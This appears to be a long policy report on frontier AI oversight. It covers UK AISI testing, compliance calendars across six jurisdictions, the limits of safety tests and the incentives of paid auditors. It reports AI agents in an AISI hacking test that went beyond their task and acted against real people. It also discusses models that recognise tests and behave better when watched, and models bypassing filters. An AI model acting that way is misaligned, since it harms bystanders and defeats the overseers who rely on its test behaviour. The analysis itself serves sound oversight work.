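The arrangement dates from the AI summit that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit produced a deal to vet companies' models before release, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The government set up the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to do the vetting.

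AISI is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, as they do with CAISI in the United States. It can share its findings with the developer and publish some of the results. In December 2026, for example, it published results on how well two OpenAI models could attack a simulated company network. It can't demand access to a model, block a release or fine a company that refuses access.

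The institute also doesn't certify models. In a letter of November 29, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), its directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Anyone who certified a model as safe would therefore be guaranteeing more than the institute thinks anyone can establish.

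If Larkfield invited AISI to test its model, government experts might get past the virus filter and help Larkfield improve it. But they might miss the fault if Larkfield gave them access only through the chat app. Larkfield could also refuse to take part without penalty under British law.

#### The plan for private assurance

The UK government also wants a larger private market for AI "assurance", its broad term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the market, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and suggested that this could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035. Most of these companies were not independent third-party assessors.

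The roadmap describes four problems: it's hard to tell which assurance services are good, there aren't enough people with the right mix of skills, companies may refuse to give assessors the information they need, and testing methods have to keep up with the technology. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers and testing laboratories.

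The government considered three ways to improve quality:

- certify or register the people who do the work;
- certify the processes they use, such as a method of testing for bias;
- accredit the firms that employ them.

The UK government chose to start with the people who assess AI systems. A group of professional and standards bodies would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and work out what information they need. A certificate or register for these professionals could come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

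The roadmap gives sensible reasons for waiting on process certification and accreditation. Certifying a process can take months and cost too much for small firms. It could also suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and make it harder to switch to a better one. Accreditation needs clear requirements, which are hard to set while firms offer very different services. These problems are probably greater for frontier models, because the tests change quickly.

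Unlike the British plan, California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate assessors and auditors through a state agency. But both governments are trying to improve the supply of auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. The British plan doesn't oblige anyone to buy assurance or show an assessor their records, so the companies with the most to hide could still choose not to hire qualified assessors.

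The roadmap also excludes the certification of AI products. It includes an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. Better methods would help whether or not Parliament later makes assessments compulsory.

#### No AI bill yet

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law, with duties matched to each system's risks and stronger independent oversight. The government replied on November 20 by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham told another parliamentary committee that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a bill.

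The UK government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would also increase fines for breaking the rules. It could help a hospital defend itself against an AI-assisted attack, but the government hasn't presented it as a duty on developers to test their models. Burnham acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

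The UK currently has no specific sanction for a frontier developer that skips safety tests, hides the results or refuses to work with AISI. A company can still be punished for breaking data protection, equality or consumer law.

#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's alternative to acting alone is an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the idea was already public in September, when Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker between other countries. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and hopes to reach agreement at the summit that November.

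The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

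The second guardrail resembles the disclosure and incident rules in California and the EU. The third could mean a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or just a right for experts to examine a model when a developer invites them. AISI already examines models by invitation, so the third guardrail would change little in Britain unless it made access compulsory.

AISI will publish more detailed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government has also offered AISI's help to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it.

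There is a good argument for seeking agreement first. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China and sell their models in many countries. Shared standards could spare them from repeating similar tests for each government and make it harder for them to avoid strict rules by moving. The United States and China both belong to the G20, as do the European Union, South Korea and Japan.

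The timing is harder to defend. Burnham warned that the world may be close to a point where AI can improve itself with little human direction, yet the agreement is a year away at best. The G20 also works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so each country would have to turn the compact into law. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit. Britain could do so on its own, for instance by requiring developers that sell frontier models there to let AISI test them.

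## What would one model release require in each jurisdiction?

Suppose Larkfield opens its new chatbot to the public on March 15, 2028, in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union, China and South Korea. Only China would require an official's acceptance before the launch. The EU would normally require independent experts to test the model, and Illinois would require an audit that might not finish until long after the launch. California, New York and South Korea wouldn't require any outside check.

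The example assumes that the law as of December 2026 still applies in 2028, so Congress hasn't displaced the state laws. It also assumes that Larkfield has signed the EU's Code of Practice, that its model meets South Korea's extra risk criteria, and that Chinese officials are willing to consider a US company's chatbot. Larkfield still has $2 billion in yearly revenue, and the model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above every compute threshold.

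### Larkfield's calendar

The first document Larkfield must file is a notification to the European Commission. If it books its computing power in March 2027, it will know then that it will cross the EU threshold, and it will have two weeks to file. The notification is therefore due about a year before any customer can use the model.

Larkfield also needs a safety framework before launch day. The three state laws count a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, and by March 2028 all three require large developers to have a framework. Larkfield also needs a current disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

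DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while the California and Illinois laws set no minimum level of local activity. This difference doesn't matter for a chatbot that people in all three states can open in a browser.

The EU's outside evaluation is the slowest step that Larkfield can plan for. If the company has to advertise for evaluators, it might keep the call open for 20 business days and then give them another 20 to test the model. Starting on January 19, eight weeks before March 15, would leave no time for public holidays or for fixing anything the evaluators found. The Chinese filing is harder to schedule because Larkfield can't be sure when the regulator will accept it.

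Larkfield will need two quite different sets of test results. The first covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, as the EU's Code requires. If Larkfield plans well, it can use the same results to keep the promises in its framework and probably to complete South Korea's risk assessment. The second set is for China and comes mostly from asking the model questions about prohibited content.

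On launch day, Larkfield publishes its transparency report for the three states and sends the AI Office its Model Report. It also sends three state offices a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, probably starting well before the launch, since staff will use the model first. The Model Report may need an update by mid-September. Larkfield must hire its Illinois auditor during 2028, but the public might not see the auditor's report until 2029.

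| Place | Trigger | Document | Reader | Outside check | Incident deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries | The public; the Office of Emergency Services alone for internal use | None required | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York | The same, with a link to the state | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The public; DIGIT for internal use and the disclosure statement | None required | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
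| Illinois | The same as California | The same as New York, plus an audit report | The public, with redactions; state officials for internal use and the disclosure statement | Yearly compliance audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations | Notification; framework; Model Report | The AI Office; the public gets summaries if necessary | Independent tests for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
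| China | A public service that could shape opinion | Safety assessment and filing, often with a separate algorithm filing | The internet regulator; the public sees the filing number | State review before launch | No fixed deadline in the generative AI rules |
| South Korea | More than 10^26 operations, plus risk criteria | Results of risk assessment and management | The science ministry | None required | No fixed deadline in Article 32 |

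### Public or confidential evidence

A reader in California learns that Larkfield's model outscored the virologists and that a filter is on. An official in Brussels also sees sample answers and learns how the testers got the 45% score and what weaknesses the filter has. The public in China and South Korea gets no test results under these rules.

The confidential European paperwork could still protect Americans. If an engineer found the missing filter in February while preparing the Model Report, Larkfield could switch the filter on everywhere before the launch. The Illinois auditor might find the same fault, but perhaps a year later.

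If Larkfield noticed the fault and didn't fix it, an honest Model Report would contradict the favorable paragraph on its website, and Larkfield could no longer say that it had published that paragraph in good faith. But California's Attorney General wouldn't automatically find out, because the AI Office has to keep the report confidential. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have an arrangement to protect it.

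### A process or a pass mark

Of the six jurisdictions, only China sets required scores. At least 90% of the Larkfield chatbot's answers must be acceptable, and the company can't lower that figure by changing its own policy. Elsewhere, compliance depends on whether Larkfield followed a process, such as setting a threshold, running its tests and acting on the results. In the EU, Larkfield must also judge the remaining risk acceptable by its own criteria and justify those criteria to the AI Office.

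A pass mark makes companies easier to compare. If Larkfield and Stonebridge both file in China, an official can compare their refusal rates, although each company will have written its own questions. Their American frameworks might have no test in common. But a pass mark for the virology test would require a legislator to decide what score is too dangerous, and that depends on the safeguards around the model. Requiring a process is the better choice there, provided that someone competent checks the developer's reasoning.

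### A duty to report or permission to release

Larkfield can launch the model in five of the six jurisdictions without waiting for an official to approve it. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements, but nobody in either state has to read a test result before March 15.

Larkfield can't launch in China until the regulator accepts its filing. This gives it a strong reason to prepare for the Chinese tests, even though they reveal little about catastrophic risk. The AI Office receives much better evidence about weapons and loss of control, but it may not read it until after the launch.

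A duty to report can also affect the release date. If the outside evaluators need until April, Larkfield could release the model in the United States in March and in Europe a month later. None of the three states requires it to wait for the European results, so Americans would be using the model while the outside evaluators were still testing it.

### Using the same evidence twice

Larkfield can reuse documents most easily among the three states. It can write one framework detailed enough for New York and publish it for all three. One transparency report will also work for all three if its summaries are in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national compliance standard. That description fits the documents but not the audit, which only Illinois requires.

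Incident reports are nearly as easy to share. Suppose that in June 2028 Larkfield loses control of the model and someone dies. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, the EU within 10 days and California within 15 days. The states require the same basic facts: the date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description. Larkfield could write one report within 72 hours, send it to every office, and add details for the EU later.

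European evidence would also be useful in Illinois, because the auditor could ask to see the evaluation records Larkfield keeps for the AI Office. The audit wouldn't replace the European evaluation, since the auditor doesn't have to test the model. One firm with the right experts might do both but would have to do them separately.

Test results prepared for China would be the least useful elsewhere. The EU's AI Office couldn't use a high score on questions about socialist values to judge whether the model can help someone grow a virus, and a virology score wouldn't complete a Chinese filing.

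#### Equivalence clauses

Each of the three state laws has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a state duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated. California's clause covers only incident reporting, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's clause, in the version published by the New York State Senate, also covers only incident reporting, but the developer must send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it sends it to federal authorities. The Illinois General Assembly's clause covers the whole act, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent or stricter outside audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates the state law.

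These clauses are of little use until the federal government has a suitable rule. Such a rule might not need an act of Congress, because the states can also designate a federal guidance document. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could publish a good standard for reporting incidents, and California and New York could then accept it. Illinois probably couldn't unless the standard also required audits.

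None of the clauses covers foreign law or the law of another state. If Larkfield reported the June death to the AI Office within two days, it would still have to report it to New York.

#### California's rule on reusing audits

SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations, also allows some reuse of audits. In the final text reproduced by GovBuddy, the state agency must try to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits and reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements". This rule is in the section on how the agency designates verification organizations, so an applicant might be able to submit an existing review of its own procedures instead of paying for a new one.

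The rule doesn't directly help Larkfield, which doesn't need an audit in California but could show its Illinois audit to customers there. Larkfield's first auditor could finish the work in 2028 without registering in California, because the state's ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029, according to Xinhua.

#### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. To meet it, a company must set an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and keep checking and improving its procedures. An outside certification body can audit the company and issue a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly follow-up visits.

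The certificate covers a company's management system, not the safety of its models. The standard includes no virology test and sets no limit on how often a filter may fail. An auditor might confirm that Larkfield has a procedure for approving new services but not try to get past the filter on any of them. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that the service they want is included.

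Larkfield could still use the certificate. All three state laws require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards, and the certificate would be good evidence of this. It could also save the Illinois auditor some work on internal controls. But none of the three states treats it as proof of compliance, and it wouldn't replace the EU's model evaluations or China's safety assessment.

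#### No mutual recognition

Mutual recognition means that two governments agree to accept each other's tests or certificates. No formal agreement appears to exist for safety tests of frontier models. The EU's AI Act allows an assessment body from another country to act as a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. This arrangement covers high-risk systems, so it could help a company selling face recognition, but it doesn't cover Larkfield's general-purpose model.

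Recognition would save money, and demand for it may grow. Singer and colleagues expect, in *Trust but Verify*, their review of California's SB 53, that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release. But repeated testing is also useful, because a second team might find what the first missed. If one team tested only Larkfield's chat app and every government accepted its report, all of them would miss the fault in the business service. Recognition therefore makes more sense for a routine check with an agreed method than for an open-ended search for dangerous abilities.

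Governments can also share evidence without promising to accept it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law would allow this, because DIGIT may send both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies. California's and Illinois's provisions on sharing reports cover incidents but don't mention these summaries, so New York might be able to send other states more than it could get back.

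## What can a safety test prove about a model?

A safety test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, because the testers have watched the model do it. A model's failure to do it proves much less, because the same model may later succeed with better instructions, more time or a bigger budget. This matters for a company like Larkfield, whose promise to add a filter depends on a single test score.

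The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on December 1, 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practice attacks. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for the model to find, but its later range, Zero Energy, does not. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself.

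*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on its computers. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

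Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a network login. It had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research section's Windows computers. AISI gave the model only this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
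| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack might be:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
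- No security staff, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's settings let a model disguise its connections as internal ones, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

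### What a regulator could conclude from it

A regulator could conclude that both Astra models can plan and carry out an attack on a small, fairly well-secured network without human help, at a price almost any criminal could afford. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and execute a new strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is close to the second criterion, and AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating.

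The router mistake weakens the result a little, because the test didn't establish whether the models could have broken in from outside as AISI had intended. But real networks contain mistakes too, and the models still had to defeat the hardened services inside.

The regulator couldn't conclude that an ordinary customer could do the same, because the public version has its safeguards on. The test also doesn't show whether a company with an alert security team would have stopped the attack. Most organizations rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy doesn't have, and their networks are usually larger and messier. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human hacker, and it hasn't yet run the test on other companies' models.

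GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are good evidence that it is worse at hacking than the Astra models under the same conditions, but they don't prove that it is safe. Sol might still succeed with a skilled person guiding it or with better supporting software.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Another test of GPT-6 Astra shows how a failure can mislead. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. On AISI's hardened range, the model succeeded in every completed run. The targets were different, so both results can be correct. A regulator who had seen only Irregular's result might have been too confident in the security of hardened networks.

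Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for getting a model to show the most it can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that models can be surprisingly sensitive to minor changes in a prompt, and that outsiders who repeat a developer's test sometimes find errors in how the developer ran it.

The computing budget a model gets during a test has become one of the most important choices in evaluation. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain on four of the benchmarks.

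| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

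Extra budget helps a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. The gains on the first two tests also varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it wasn't.

A larger token budget and feedback should both help a model with hacking, since an attacker quickly finds out whether an attack has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, reports that about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished an earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

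The number of tokens a model may use can change a test's result substantially. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a skilled human would need, and estimates the longest tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, though the larger figure is rough because AISI has few tasks that long. AISI warns against reading a single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

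Suppose Larkfield had given its model one attempt at each virology question, with no search tools, and the model had scored 20%. That is below the 22% trigger in Larkfield's framework, so the company could have released the model without a filter and still kept its promise. A compliance auditor would have found nothing wrong. With tools and several attempts, the same model might have scored 45%.

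A model's failure is fairly strong evidence that it can't yet do a task if skilled testers gave it good tools and a large budget, and its score stopped rising long before the budget ran out. AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that makes a failure informative. Cost is a poor reason to stop early on a single task, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, but the total rises when testers need many tasks and many repeats. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a score can level off because of a time limit or a clumsy setup, and they want evaluators to report such choices with the score.

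### How many trials would rule out a rare failure?

Testing a safeguard raises a different problem, because a filter that almost always works can still fail often enough to matter. Suppose testers send Larkfield's virus filter 1,000 dangerous requests and it blocks them all. If the filter's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make the chance exactly 5%:

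*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%

A failure rate above 0.3% would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the testers can reasonably rule it out. They can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, at which the filter would let through about 30,000 of the next 10 million similar requests. The true number might also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

To establish that a model fails at most once in 10 million trials, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Hardly anyone could write that many good test questions, let alone check the answers. A 90% pass mark, such as China's, is much further from ruling out rare failures.

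The same formula shows why a few trials are enough to establish a danger. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, with the same confidence, that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under those conditions. For most purposes, one success would be enough to worry a regulator.

#### Why real use is different

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and similar to the requests the filter will later receive, but neither assumption is likely to be true.

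Testers often reword the same question many times. If Larkfield's 1,000 requests were 50 questions, each phrased in 20 ways, they could provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials. The upper bound would then be nearly 6%.

Attackers also look for requests that work rather than picking them at random, and when somebody finds a phrase that gets past the filter, thousands of people can copy it. Even without such a phrase, an attacker who made about 230 independent attempts at a failure rate of 0.3% would have an even chance of getting through at least once. Larkfield could reduce that chance by suspending accounts that keep trying, which is a reason to test the whole system and not only the filter.

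A test can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used only deliberate attempts to get around the model's rules, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's own refusals, so the result doesn't mean that 8.5% of all harmful requests succeed. The comparison between the two models is more useful than either number alone.

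### Does the test measure the risk in the law?

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to judge. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Reviewers should ask whether these exercises measure the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. In July 2026, David Slater of the security testing company Armadin told Axios that testers were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). AISI's Zero Energy cyber range is a large step closer, but like AISI's earlier ranges, it had no active defenders.

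What a safety test can prove also depends on which law the test is for. Under California's SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the harm could be catastrophic. Zero Energy is good evidence about the first condition, since the models worked alone. But it doesn't measure the damage, and taking over one small network falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster. A regulator would also need evidence about what kinds of networks the models could attack and how many at once.

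The EU's Code of Practice also covers the risk that a model helps human attackers. The most relevant experiment for that risk would compare hackers with and without the model, which AISI didn't attempt. AISI's result is therefore more complete evidence about the risks California covers than about those the EU covers.

A benchmark can also mislead if its answers have appeared online, because a model may have learned them in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had memorized the old ones. Either way, a regulator who saw only the 100% score would have learned little about how the model handles new flaws.

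Government testers can reduce this problem by writing their own questions and keeping them private. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this for software engineering and found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on its uncontaminated benchmark.

### What happens before and after the test

#### Changes to the model

A test result applies to the version tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, but a developer can keep adjusting a model up to and after its launch.

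Changes to a model can be important even if its name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one solved a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can noticeably change estimates of what AI can do.

An update that makes a model more helpful might also reopen a gap in its safeguards that an earlier update had closed. OpenAI describes running old attacks against the new model to check that they still fail. This is a sensible precaution, but it only catches known weaknesses that have returned, not new ones.

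A model can become more dangerous without changing. Other people may build better tools for it, and AISI points out that large token budgets become affordable as the price of tokens falls. An attack that costs $50,000 this year might cost $500 in a few years. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date as well as a version number.

#### Use inside the company

Some testing has to happen well before release. While Astra was still an upcoming model, its preliminary results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level. If thieves had copied the model then, or if it had evaded the company's controls, even a perfect report on launch day would have come too late. OpenAI has an alignment evaluation, which checks how a model tends to behave and can block it from internal use. Larkfield's equivalent would be to run the virology test before its own engineers start using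 the model, and again as training continues.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These were reasonable steps, but a model with restricted internet access may perform worse in a test than it would in a criminal's hands.

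#### Models that recognize a test

Researchers have found that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model might then behave better than it would with ordinary users, or show less ability than it has. This casts little doubt on the Zero Energy result, because a model that recovers the password is clearly able to. But it is a serious problem for tests of behavior. If Larkfield's model never tries to get around its controls in 1,000 tests, it may be trustworthy, or it may have behaved well only because it detected the tests.

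### What a certificate can support now

A certificate is only as strong as the evidence for its exact wording. Suppose an outside assessor had all the access it needed and thoroughly examined Larkfield's model and its filter. The assessor could honestly sign the claims on the left but not those on the right.

| Current tests can support | Current tests can't support |
|---|---|
| This version completed a dangerous task under these conditions. | The model can't do anything as dangerous as that. |
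| Skilled testers with these tools and this budget couldn't get the model to complete the task. | Nobody could get the model to complete it. |
| The filter blocked all 1,000 test requests, so it probably fails on less than 0.3% of similar, independent ones. | The filter will stop every determined attacker. |
| The filter was running on every service on the day of the check. | The filter will keep running after the next update. |
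| The model behaved well in these tests. | The model will behave well when it thinks nobody is watching. |
| The developer ran the tests it had promised and reported the results accurately. | The model is safe. |

Some of the claims on the left come from testing the model and others from checking how the company works. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* for examining both, because each gives an incomplete signal on its own.

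It is fair to ask why governments should require tests that can't establish safety. A pass might even do harm by giving customers and officials too much confidence. CDT adds that testers can overlook dangers because it's hard to predict how people will use or misuse a model.

Imperfect tests still catch some dangers. OpenAI's early tests revealed Astra's hacking ability before the release, and the company put more work into the model's refusals. The Zero Energy result led the National Cyber Security Centre to tell British organizations to reassess their defenses. Neither finding required a test that could prove a model safe. Imperfect tests are worth having as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety. For Larkfield, a high virology score should switch the filter on, but a low score from a quick, cheap test shouldn't be enough to leave it off.

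## Can an auditor paid by the developer be relied on?

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient. The best experiment on this conflict of interest involved pollution auditors in India. Many reported false results, but they reported far more honestly when someone other than the audited company chose and paid them. AI auditors have the same incentive to be lenient. They also depend on the developer for most of their evidence, so a company can influence even an auditor that takes no fee.

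### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

Suppose Larkfield pays a firm $2 million for its Illinois audit. The auditor finds the missing filter in November, and the contract comes up for renewal in January. Illinois doesn't let the fee depend on the result, but Larkfield can hire another auditor next year, and other developers looking for one will read the report too.

The auditor could be lenient with Larkfield without lying. Illinois doesn't define a "material" deviation, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely come to believe that a missing filter isn't material. Larkfield could also ask several firms how they interpret the word before it hires one.

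An auditor has a reputation to protect, since nobody would value the signature of a firm known to pass everyone. But this only encourages careful audits if customers can find out which ones were bad. A poor audit of a virus filter might never be discovered, because most missing safeguards don't lead to a disaster.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

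Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- a separate technical agency repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the character of the firms.

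The plants' emissions also fell under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

An auditor paid by an AI developer has almost the same motive for leniency as one paid by a factory, but some of the auditor's findings are harder to check. A second inspector can repeat a reading from a factory chimney and compare it with the same legal limit. A compliance audit of an AI service can be fairly similar, because a filter either runs on the service or doesn't. In an adequacy assessment, however, two honest experts might disagree about whether a filter that fails one time in fifty is good enough,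 and repeating the check couldn't settle which of them was right.

AI audits are easier to check than chimney audits in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model months later, provided the developer has kept it along with the logs and settings.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

| Remedy | How it would work for Larkfield | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
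| Random or government assignment | Larkfield can't pick the most lenient firm | There must be several qualified firms to choose from |
| Common fund | Developers pay a levy, and the fund pays the auditors | The fund must pay enough for a thorough audit |
| Repeat checks | A second team repeats part of the audit without warning | Judgements are harder to check than facts |
| Rotation | Larkfield must change its auditor every few years | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |
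| Liability | Victims can sue a careless auditor | Disasters are rare, and a small firm couldn't pay for one |
| Loss of licence | The state can stop a bad auditor from working | The state first has to discover that the audit was bad |

Repeat checks may be the most useful of these because some of the others depend on them. For example, a state can't take away an auditor's licence for careless work that nobody has noticed. Rechecking one audit in five could be enough to make every auditor worry about being checked.

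Assigning auditors to developers, as Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act proposes, is of limited use if the developers still pay them. When the European Commission assigns a notified body to a company, the company still pays the fee, so the notified body may want to avoid a dispute over it.

EU law generally requires rotation in financial auditing, making listed companies change their audit firm after ten years. An auditor that expects to lose the client has less reason to please it, unless it hopes to sell the company something else afterwards. Ten years would be far too long for AI, but frequent changes would be hard while so few firms understand frontier models.

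### What the breast-implant scandal adds

Changing who pays the auditor would not on its own have prevented one of the worst failures of European product certification. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold CE-marked breast implants but secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

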